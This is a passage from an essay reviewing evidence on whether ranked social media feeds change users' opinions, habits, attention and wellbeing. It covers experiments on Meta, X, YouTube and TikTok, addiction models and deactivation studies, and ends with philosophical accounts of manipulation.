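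Meta's involvement is one reason to be cautious about the findings. Meta could not censor them, and it could reject research questions only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. However, Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the collaboration, said that while the studies were rigorous, Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment changed only part of what participants saw. Their friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on. Some participants also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, where software still chose what they saw. And as Milli and colleagues point out, changing some readers' feeds can't show how ranking affects what people write.

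### Switching ranking on and off on X

Guess and colleagues took ranking away from people who were used to it, but did not test what happens when people get a ranked feed for the first time. Gauthier and colleagues could test both, because in 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed they used. About three-quarters used the ranked feed, which was the default.

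The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for seven weeks that summer, and surveyed them again. 4,965 people finished, of whom 1,206 had started on the chronological feed. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
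|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who moved to the ranked feed became more conservative on all three political questions than people who stayed on the chronological one. On all the policy and current-events questions combined, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), so the true effect could be very small or fairly modest. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off made a difference of only 0.02, which could easily be chance. That comparison included three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the weaker result.

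Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

After seven weeks, the people who had moved to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as those who had been using it all along. This would be expected if a ranked feed has most of its political effect early and had already affected its long-standing users. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have differed in other ways. Users of the chronological feed tended to be older and better educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found that only switching ranking on had an effect. They could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured,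 such as a wish to be in control.

### The accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think switching ranking off did so little because of the accounts people follow. People who moved to X's ranked feed began following more conservative activists. That feed showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts 3% more often. It also showed posts from political activists 27% more often and posts from news organisations 58% less often.

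Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in their chronological feed too. At the end of the experiment, the researchers checked participants' chronological feeds. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never switched. If they had switched back, they would still have seen some of what the ranking had introduced them to.

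An earlier Twitter experiment also suggests that the first accounts people follow matter a great deal. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes automated accounts that began by following either left-leaning or right-leaning sources. Those that started on the right kept seeing mostly conservative material, while those that started on the left drifted towards the centre.

This explanation probably covers only part of the shift in opinions. Only about 12% of the people who moved to the ranked feed followed any conservative account afterwards, compared with 8% of those who didn't move. That gap is smaller than the gaps in opinion about Trump and Ukraine. Seeing the posts may have changed some people's minds, and they might keep their new opinions after the posts stop. The feed has changed people if their new opinions would last without the accounts they started following,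 but if the opinions depend on those accounts, unfollowing them might reverse the shift.

### Do the experiments disagree?

The results from X and Meta conflict less than they seem to. On both platforms, switching ranking off did not change people's political attitudes, but only the X experiment also switched it on for people who had been using an unranked feed. Switching it on changed some opinions about policy and current events, but not party loyalty or hostility to the other side, which were closer to the Meta researchers' main interests.

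The platforms' feeds also differed. The chronological feed contained more political content than the ranked one on Facebook and Instagram, but less on X. Switching ranking on for Facebook users might therefore have shown them less politics, and could easily have left their opinions unchanged.

Researchers on the Meta project suggested that three months might have been too short, and that opinions are especially hard to change during a presidential campaign. The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with the X experiment, in which seven weeks was enough. The second is more plausible, since that experiment took place more than a year before an election.

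Experiments in which people leave a platform offer a further check, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which giving up Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, giving up Facebook before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These findings fit the explanation about followed accounts, but they are weak evidence for it because giving up Facebook changes so much else in a person's day.

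### Recommendations on YouTube

Liu and colleagues quote the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in 2018 that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She thought its recommendations led people to more and more extreme videos.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested whether recommendations were more partisan than the videos people chose for themselves. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of them from a group that favoured far-right news channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's suggestions, with one taking the top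 video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

The accounts that followed the suggestions watched videos that were less partisan, on average, than those watched by the account copying the person's viewing. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the account had previously watched 30 or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a long history.

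Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences. Their method shows that YouTube wasn't pushing these viewers further to the right at the time, but it can't show where the viewers' preferences came from. It attributes any gap between what a person watched and what YouTube suggested to the person's own preference, even if earlier recommendations had given them a taste for far-right channels.

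Liu and colleagues did measure opinions, in four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of the experiments, people used a website that looked like YouTube and watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video they chose the next from four real YouTube recommendations. For some people, two of the four took the same side as the last video, and for others three did.

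The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly any of their opinions. They raised the share of like-minded videos by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, when choosing recommendations at random would have raised it by about 12. The largest clear effect of the slant on opinions was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first video, which the researchers assigned, had more influence. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

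In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Both kinds of series had the same effect on opinions. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, so they were presumably paying attention.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that a session of slanted recommendations radicalises ordinary viewers. They are much weaker evidence about a year of nightly use, since the average session lasted 23 minutes. The recommendations also were not based on what each person had watched before, while Russell's argument is about software that learns which sequence of recommendations works on each person.

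### TikTok during the 2024 election

TikTok's main feed gives people fewer choices than YouTube, where they also search and subscribe, so the software's part is easier to isolate. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, set up new accounts on 21 phones each week for 27 weeks before the election. Most of the accounts first played up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels matched by followers and likes. For the next six days they played whatever TikTok showed them. Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, reports that the accounts played ten seconds of every video, so none could signal more interest in one than in another.

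Of 567 attempts, 323 worked, producing more than 280,000 recommendations. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos favouring the other side. Attack videos explained most of this. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos recommended to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those recommended to Republican accounts.

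The accounts all behaved alike, so their own choices can't explain the difference, but other people's choices might. If real Democrats tend to watch attacks on their party to the end, perhaps out of annoyance, TikTok could learn to show such videos to any account that looks Democratic. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule this out by building 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it relied only on publicly visible numbers, such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. All of the models predicted a smaller Republican lean than the researchers observed.

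These models leave out how long people watched each video, which only TikTok knows and which matters a great deal to its ranking. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, told Dolan that differences in how people engage can't explain the pattern, but the published study claims only that observable engagement can't explain it. Also, 8 of the 12 Democratic channels used to train the accounts belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* cites the team's earlier audit of YouTube, which found a lean to the left, so feeds don't all favour the same side.

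Even a perfect audit of this kind could not show whether feeds change people, because automated accounts have no opinions to change. Talal Rahwan, another of the researchers, told Dolan that "we measure exposure, not persuasion".

### Opinions, habits and tastes

The X experiment is good evidence that a ranked feed can change some opinions, at least for a while. The effect was small, and it appeared on one platform in one summer. The evidence that feeds change habits is stronger. People use Facebook and Instagram less when their feeds aren't ranked, they choose different videos when the recommendations change, and on X they kept following accounts that the ranked feed had led them to.

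These studies did not test whether feeds change people's tastes or interests. The X experiment comes closest. Entertainment accounts supplied about 52% of posts in the ranked feed and 42% in the chronological one, but people who moved to the ranked feed did not follow a noticeably larger share of entertainment accounts afterwards. However, someone can develop a taste for prank videos without following the accounts that post them, particularly when the feed shows the videos anyway.

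The political results are a poor guide to how feeds would affect tastes, because views on the news moved in seven weeks and party loyalties did not. A liking for pranks might shift as easily as a view of a foreign president, or it might be as settled as a long-held party loyalty.

Russell's argument also requires that the change in people raises their engagement. People who moved to X's ranked feed became both more conservative and more engaged, but the researchers did not show that the political shift caused the extra engagement. The ranked posts may have been more interesting, and X may have promoted conservative posts for unrelated reasons.

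### An experiment that could decide it

A platform could adapt the six-month test of humour by having people rate videos on many subjects instead of comedy alone. The test would recruit new users, since long-standing users may already have changed, and compare three feeds. One would rank videos by predicted immediate responses. Another would be trained on whether people return over the following months, so changing their tastes could improve its results. The third would show everyone the same varied selection, whatever they watched.

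Everyone would then move to the feed that ranks by immediate responses. At that point, the platform would delete the viewing history and list of followed accounts for a random half of each group, rather than for everyone as in the humour test. If the groups' tastes still differed three months later, but only among people who had kept these records, the feeds would have worked mainly by changing what people went on seeing. If the differences were just as large among people whose records had been deleted, the feeds would have changed the people themselves.

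Comparing the feed that plans ahead with the short-sighted one would test Russell's argument. If the feed that plans ahead moved people further towards the tastes that produce the most engagement, and the difference lasted, he would be right about both the incentive and its effect on real people. If both feeds left people's tastes where the varied feed left them, the main claim of the manipulation view would be wrong, though the complaint that feeds keep people up past midnight could still be true.

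Detecting an effect as large as the one on opinions at X would take about 1,090 people in each of six groups, or 6,540 in all, by the same formula as for the humour test. Gauthier and colleagues lost about 18% of their participants between surveys, and at that rate the study would have to start with roughly 8,000. It would probably lose more over nine months. Liu and colleagues struggled to find enough people even for 23-minute sessions, so researchers would again need a platform's help.

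## Do feeds harm concentration, self-control and wellbeing?

Someone who watches pranks every night for a year could keep the same tastes and opinions and still be worse off, because they sleep less, struggle to finish a book or feel low. Researchers have looked for such harms in hundreds of studies, but very few examine ranking. A person watching TikTok in bed is using a phone, a social network, a stream of very short videos and a recommender system at once. If they give up the phone and feel better, any of these could be the reason.

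### Short videos and poor attention

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies of short-video use, covering 98,299 participants. Heavier users tended to do worse on measures of cognition, with an average correlation of −0.34. The correlation was −0.38 for attention and −0.41 for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. A correlation of −0.38 means that someone who watches more than the typical person has about a 62% chance of having below-average attention, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

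These figures don't show that short videos damage attention. Nguyen and colleagues urge caution because 87% of the studies were correlational, meaning that researchers measured people's habits and abilities without changing either. Poor attention could easily come first, since short videos suit someone who struggles to follow a novel better than they suit a keen reader. Bad sleep or an anxious month could also lead to both more scrolling and worse concentration. Only about half the studies adjusted for other differences between people, most often age and gender. Roughly one in ten adjusted for other social media use, so most can't separate the effect of short videos from that of other platforms such as Facebook.

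The results also depend on how researchers measured use. According to the news site Silicon Canals, time spent on the apps had only a weak link to cognition, while scores on addiction-style questionnaires had a much stronger one. These questionnaires measure how hard people find it to stop using the apps, which is close to what psychologists mean by poor inhibitory control, so part of the correlation may come from measuring the same trait twice.

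Short videos could plausibly do harm. Their fast pace may make slower tasks such as reading feel dull, and swiping may train people to abandon anything that isn't immediately exciting. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a study by Lin and others in which heavier users had poorer sustained attention, but a long-term experiment found no significant change after people used short videos.

### Forgetting what you meant to do

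Short experiments have found an effect on prospective memory, the ability to remember to carry out a plan while doing something else. For example, someone watching prank videos relies on it to remember that they planned to put the phone down at eleven.

Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, had 60 people decide whether strings of letters were real German words. They also had to remember to press a different key whenever the word for blue, purple or green appeared. Halfway through, each person took a ten-minute break to rest, scroll through their own Twitter feed, watch one YouTube video or scroll through their own TikTok feed. Afterwards the TikTok group was significantly worse at remembering to press the different key, while the Twitter and YouTube groups were not.

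The groups differed in more than how they spent their breaks. The researchers randomly assigned people either to rest or to use the app they already used most, so that their feeds would be personalised. People were therefore not randomly assigned to a particular app, and TikTok users may differ from Twitter users in ways that affect memory. The YouTube group, however, chose one video from a list of ten, so it had no personalised feed and no reason to swipe.

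Barton and Smyth (2025), in *Context-switching in short-form videos*, came closer to finding the cause by letting some people switch freely between short videos and limiting how often others could switch. Prospective memory got worse with free switching and improved with limited switching. If this is right, the harm comes from how often people switch videos, and how the platform picks them may not matter.

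Both experiments were small. Barton and Smyth had 45 people in three groups. By the usual power calculation, groups of 15 give researchers an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about one standard deviation or larger, which would be a very large effect for a few minutes of television or TikTok. Small studies that find an effect therefore tend to overestimate its size. It is also hard to see why limited switching should improve memory.

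Petrova (2026), in *Brain scans shed light on how short videos impair memory*, reports on another experiment in which people remembered less from a series of short videos than from one continuous video. This could be because switching between videos disrupts memory, or because a continuous video is easier to recall when its parts are connected. None of these experiments tested whether people who scroll every night concentrate worse the next morning, which is what most parents and teachers worry about.

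### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested longer-lasting effects in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*. They recruited 467 people who agreed to let an app block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call and text, and could go online with a laptop or tablet. Half started at once, and the others waited two weeks, serving as a comparison group in the meantime.

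Average phone use in the first group fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. The group's performance on a computer task requiring steady attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. The waiting group improved by a similar amount, but only after its own block began. This is better evidence than a correlation, and wishful thinking is less likely to affect results on a computer task than answers to a questionnaire.

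Keeping to the block was difficult. Only 266 people set up the app, and 119 of them kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The researchers rightly included people who broke the rules in their main analysis, but about a third of participants did not complete all three surveys. Those who completed them had better mental health and attention at the start. All the participants had volunteered to give up mobile internet, so they may have been unusually likely to benefit.

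The experiment provides little evidence about ranking. The block removed email, news, maps and games along with TikTok, and people could still scroll through their feeds on a laptop. During the block, they spent more time exercising, seeing friends in person and being outdoors, and slept slightly more. These changes explained part of the improvement, but a phone with a chronological feed might have taken just as much time away from these activities.

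### What economists mean by addiction

Psychiatrists' main diagnostic manual lists gambling disorder but not social media addiction, and researchers disagree about how to define the latter. Economists use a definition they can measure. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. A habit forms when using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. A person has a self-control problem when they use something more than they would have chosen to in advance.

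Forming a habit isn't necessarily bad, since people who practise the piano also come to want to play more. But it makes a lapse in self-control more harmful. If the prank viewer stays up an extra half hour tonight, they lose that time and will be a little more tempted tomorrow.

Economists often represent a habit as a stock that builds up with use and fades without it:

stock next period = (1 − δ) × stock now + use now

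Here δ is the share of the stock that fades in each period. The larger the stock, the more a person wants to use the product.

### Paying people to use social media less

To measure both parts, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. They studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

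Researchers tested for habit formation by paying a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. Without a habit, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

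To test self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits on their own apps. When someone reached a limit, the app closed, and most people could not override it immediately. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for it, because they could limit their use without it.

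The results can be combined in a rough calculation. Treat three weeks as one period, and suppose that each minute in the stock adds k minutes to daily use. Cutting 56 minutes in one period lowered use by 19 in the next, so k is 19/56, or 0.34. The further fall to 12 minutes implies that about 29% of the stock survives from one period to the next, so δ is 0.71. If temptation adds 22 minutes a day before any habit has formed, the long-run total is

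22 / (1 − 0.34/0.71) = about 42 minutes a day

The researchers' own model, which is more elaborate and also allows for people misjudging themselves, gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use. Participants predicted quite accurately how the payments would affect their later use, but they hardly cut down beforehand when told that payments were coming. They seemed to know about the habit and ignore it. They also underestimated their future use by about 4%, even after being reminded how much they had used the apps recently.

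People differ widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The prank viewer may belong to the minority with a serious problem, or to the large group who would like to cut down somewhat.

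Both treatments also reduced behaviour people tend to regret. Participants reported fewer occasions when they used their phones for longer than intended, lost sleep because of them or scrolled mindlessly, and their screen time came closer to what they considered ideal. But Allcott and colleagues do not conclude that people would be better off without social media. They put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

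The 31% figure is an estimate of how much people overuse these apps, although it is often treated as the share of social media use that feeds cause. The experiment did not vary people's feeds, so it could not isolate their effect. The figure includes web browsing, which mostly has no feed, and leaves out TikTok. People can also fail to control habits that don't depend on a feed, such as checking messages from friends. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos had spread to every major app, and its surveys walked participants through setting their limits.

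### A binge that peaks after seven minutes

A more recent model deals with short videos directly. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, applied the economists' idea of a stock to a single viewing session. They assumed that a person's preference for a video depends on how long they watch it (C) and on how much they have already watched in the session (T):

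preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT

The first term is the initial appeal of watching, and the second is the point at which more watching becomes tiresome. The researchers call the third term, w, the strength of addiction. If w is above zero, earlier watching makes the current video more appealing.

The researchers fitted the model to about a million viewing records from 10,000 volunteers and to records from 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou, and w was positive in both datasets. The appeal of watching rose for the first 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 minutes in the other, then declined as people tired. They found almost no such rise when people looked at ads on a shopping site. They see the pattern as similar to substance abuse.

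That comparison seems much too strong. The model infers preference from clicks and from the share of each video that people watched, so a tired viewer who lets a prank run to the end counts as someone who liked it. With the setting the researchers used, a video's weight in the stock falls by 90% with each step along the sequence, so nearly all of the stock comes from one video. This could describe momentum within an evening, but not a habit that builds up over months. The model also doesn't show that people wanted to stop. Someone who gets more absorbed in a detective story over the first few chapters would produce a similar curve.

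Xu and colleagues then changed the ranking, which few researchers in this area have done. They trained a language model to imitate users' watch times, then reordered each session's videos so that less popular categories moved up. The simulated peak came after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and w became negative. They conclude that variety disrupts addictive patterns, but a feed could also get this result by showing people videos they like less. The researchers add that platforms could use the same model to detect when adult users are getting tired and retain them for longer.

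### Students who would rather the app didn't exist

People with perfect self-control can also use an app more than they would like. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that economists' standard measure of a product's value to its users takes everyone else's use as given. It therefore misses the possibility that an app makes life worse for people who don't use it. For example, a student who quits Instagram while everybody else stays may miss invitations and jokes.

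Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student's wellbeing is 0 points if nobody has the app, −20 if everyone has it, and −70 if everyone except the student has it. A student who quit alone would lose 50 points, so they would demand a lot of money to do it. An economist who looked only at that payment would conclude that the app is worth 50 points to the student, even though the student would gain 20 points if it disappeared for everyone.

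Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments, with real money at stake, on college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Both apps made students better off by the standard measure, but the result turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. They report that large shares of active users would prefer that each platform did not exist.

This fits the 25-year-old who kept TikTok because his friends send him videos, and it weakens Zuckerberg's argument that people wouldn't keep using a product that was bad for them. But it is not evidence of addiction, since a time limit would do nothing for someone who is mainly afraid of being left out. Nor does it count against ranking in particular, because the same trap could exist with a chronological feed and the students may have had many reasons for wanting the apps gone. Addiction and the fear of being left out can make each other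 worse, as Allcott and colleagues point out, because one person's overuse gives their friends more reason to be online.

### Six weeks off Facebook or Instagram

The best evidence on wellbeing comes from experiments that pay people to leave a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, which was part of the same project with Meta that tested chronological feeds. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups experienced leaving.

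Afterwards everyone reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Those who had left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better, and those who had left Instagram 0.041 better. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the 50th percentile to just past the 52nd. The average psychological intervention, such as a course of therapy or training, has an effect more than four times as large.

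The American magazine Reason (2025) criticised a post on X about these results for emphasising the Instagram figure, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. That is correct, but the adjustment covered 61 outcomes, most of them political. The unadjusted result is a reasonable guide for someone who was interested only in mood from the start, and it would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if there were no real effect.

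Smaller experiments by some of the same economists had similar results, although they did not all measure wellbeing in the same way.

| What people gave up | For how long | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, in an earlier experiment | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, before the 2020 election | 5 weeks longer than others | 0.060 |
| Instagram, before the 2020 election | 5 weeks longer than others | 0.041 |
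| 56 minutes a day of several apps, for payment | 3 weeks | 0.09 |
| About 24 minutes a day of several apps, using time limits | up to 6 weeks | 0.04 (could be chance) |

In the experiment with payments, the gain came mainly from people saying they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change.

Castelo and colleagues reported much larger gains from blocking mobile internet, of 0.45 for wellbeing and 0.56 for mental health. They note that the effect on depression was larger than that of antidepressants. These numbers are on a different scale, because they divide the average change by the spread in how much individuals changed, while the deactivation study divides by the spread in how people feel. If people's scores before and after the block had a correlation of 0.8, an effect of 0.56 on the first scale would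 be about 0.35 on the second, still much larger than 0.060. But antidepressants are tested against a placebo, and there is no placebo for blocking mobile internet, so people who expect a digital detox to help may report that it did.

The deactivation study could also understate the benefits of leaving feeds altogether. Phone records showed that people who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who gave up Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore largely compared Facebook or Instagram with whatever people opened instead, which for many was probably another feed. Participants also left without their friends. They might have missed less and benefited more if their whole class or office had stopped at once.

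People may not need to give up their smartphones completely to benefit. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people stopped using their smartphones for a week and others used them for an hour less a day. Both groups improved, but four months later the benefits were larger and steadier in the group that had only cut down. Participants estimated their own phone use, and such estimates are unreliable.

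### The argument about teenagers

None of these deactivation results come from children, who are at the centre of the public argument. Each side of that argument wrote a chapter for the World Happiness Report in 2026.

In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) ask whether social media is reasonably safe for children, which they call the product safety question. Jonathan Haidt is a social psychologist at New York University and the author of the bestseller *The Anxious Generation*. He and Zachary Rausch give seven lines of evidence that social media is not reasonably safe for children, including surveys of young people and their parents, company documents, studies that follow people over time and experiments in which people cut down on social media. They argue that there is "overwhelming evidence of severe and widespread direct harms", and that these harms are on a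 scale that has changed the mental health of whole populations.

In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health to examine how scientific organisations have reached such different conclusions from similar research. The reports had less than 1% of their sources in common. A politician can therefore find an authoritative report to support a ban or oppose it, and neither report will have considered most of the other's evidence.

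Large studies of teenagers tend to find weak effects or none. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* describes a Manchester study that found no detectable effect on mental health. It also cites a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents, in which digital technology explained 0.4% of the differences in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes did. The Manchester researchers took measurements a year apart, so they could have missed problems that lasted only a few months. Ingram, in *Social media and teen mental health*, replies that serious problems would still be obvious after a year.

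The order of events matters here too. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published on After Babel, a site associated with Haidt, reviews six studies that follow teenagers over time. If Haidt is right, heavy use comes first and poor mental health follows, especially among girls. If unhappy teenagers turn to their phones for comfort, the order would be reversed. Both could happen in the same person, and they would be hard to separate with a yearly survey. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, challenged Haidt's thesis in a review for *Nature*, and Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* describes her more recent talk arguing against bans.

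The two sides are partly answering different questions, as Platformer says. If an app worsened the mental health of one teenager in twenty by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations. Most researchers would call that tiny, but in a school of 1,000 pupils, 50 would have much worse mental health. A small average effect is therefore poor evidence that a product is safe. It is also poor evidence for Haidt and Rausch's larger claim, because explaining a population-wide decline requires either a large average effect or very many affected children.

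The election experiment offers some support for Haidt's concern about girls, since women aged 18 to 24 seemed to account for most of the Instagram effect. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so other researchers need to repeat it. But young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022 on a similar measure, about nine times the average effect of leaving Instagram. The effect on adults of leaving for five weeks may be a bad guide to the effect on teenagers of five years of use, but the gap is large enough that other causes could explain much of the decline.

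A second meta-analysis, by Tang and colleagues (2026), also links heavier use of short videos to worse mental health. They ask for experiments to establish the cause, as do Nguyen and colleagues, who found a correlation of −0.21.

Haidt and Rausch use company documents, which can show things that surveys can't. The documents that jurors have seen, such as Instagram's targets for daily minutes, are good evidence of what Meta knew and prioritised. They are weaker evidence of how much harm its apps did, since a worried employee's memo may rest on the same correlations as outside studies. Meta and TikTok dispute the charges against them, but they could measure any harm much better than their critics, because they can switch off autoplay for a million randomly chosen users and ask how those people feel.

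### Separating ranking from everything else

Only a few findings concern ranking itself. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when researchers switched ranking off, so ranking may contribute to overuse, but people may have valued some of the time they lost. Twitter's ranked posts made readers feel angrier and slightly happier than the newest posts did, though only while they were reading. When researchers hid toxic posts, which a ranked feed might promote, people felt worse.

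Facebook's early history helps test the idea that ranking is the main cause. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri and others of Facebook's spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005, which found that students' mental health got worse when Facebook arrived. The site had no News Feed then, ranked or otherwise, so something else about it must have been responsible. Comparing oneself with classmates is an obvious candidate.

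Researchers could isolate the effect of personalised ranking by giving two groups the same app, with the same autoplay and endless scroll. One group would see their own feeds. Each person in the other group would see an exact copy of a stranger's feed, shared by a volunteer of about the same age. Both groups would see popular short videos chosen by software, so they would differ only in whether the videos had been chosen for them.

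Each evening, participants would say how long they meant to watch. If people with their own feeds overran by more, that would show that personalisation makes self-control harder, apart from any effect of autoplay. An attention test the next morning would show whether any effect on concentration lasts overnight, and questions about mood over three months would measure wellbeing. Detecting an effect on mood would require by far the most participants. If personalisation accounted for half the effect of leaving Facebook, which would be 0.03 standard deviations, researchers would need about 17,400 people in each group to detect it, or roughly 35,000 in all. About as many people took part in the deactivation study.

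The results might surprise critics. People would probably swipe past videos from a stranger's feed faster than videos from their own, and in Barton and Smyth's experiment it was free switching that harmed memory. A well-matched feed could therefore keep the prank viewer up later but disturb their concentration less per minute than a poorly matched one. The researchers would need to record every swipe and have some people in both groups watch for a fixed half hour, to separate the effect of the match from those of pace and time.

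## When does steering attention count as manipulation?

Suppose that experiment showed that personalised feeds do keep people up later than they intended. Critics would call this manipulation, and defenders would say the feeds had just found better videos. Which side is right depends partly on what manipulation means, which philosophers haven't agreed on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most definitions into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. Each group misses some clear cases. For example, definitions based on trickery don't cover nagging, and those based on pressure don't cover a well-told lie.

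Four cases help to show what the main definitions imply:

- A comedian pauses before a punchline to hold the room.
- A feed shows someone funny clips, and the next morning they are glad they watched.
- A feed shows someone funny clips, and the next morning they wish they hadn't watched.
- A feed shows someone cruel pranks, which they used to dislike, until they enjoy them.

### Influence that people don't notice

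Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, are both open by comparison. Researchers still use this definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, describes AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them.

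The definition concerns how an influence affects people's decision-making, regardless of the results. Susser and colleagues think a nutrition label is not manipulative, but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice. Placing the food there may still be justified, but they hold that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because it leaves people unable to understand their own choices.

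The comedian passes this test easily, because people go to a comedy club to laugh, and anyone who wondered why a joke worked could notice the pause. The clips one viewer endorsed and the clips the other regretted must get the same verdict if the feed chose them in the same way. If it matched clips to tastes the viewers knew they had, neither feed manipulated anyone. If somebody designed it to offer the most gripping clips when people are too tired to stop, and viewers couldn't easily tell, both feeds manipulated their viewers, even though one viewer was happy the next morning.

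The acquired taste for cruel pranks is the most likely of the four to be covert, because people rarely notice a change that takes a year. But the definition also requires that somebody intended the influence, and perhaps nobody did.

### Whose intention?

Susser and colleagues treat technology as a tool people use to manipulate others. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers whether the company, its employees or the algorithm could have the necessary intention, and finds problems with each. Philosophers dispute whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend, and its public statements are too carefully managed to be good evidence of what it intends. A company may cause harm that no individual employee could have foreseen. Whether software has intentions is even more controversial.

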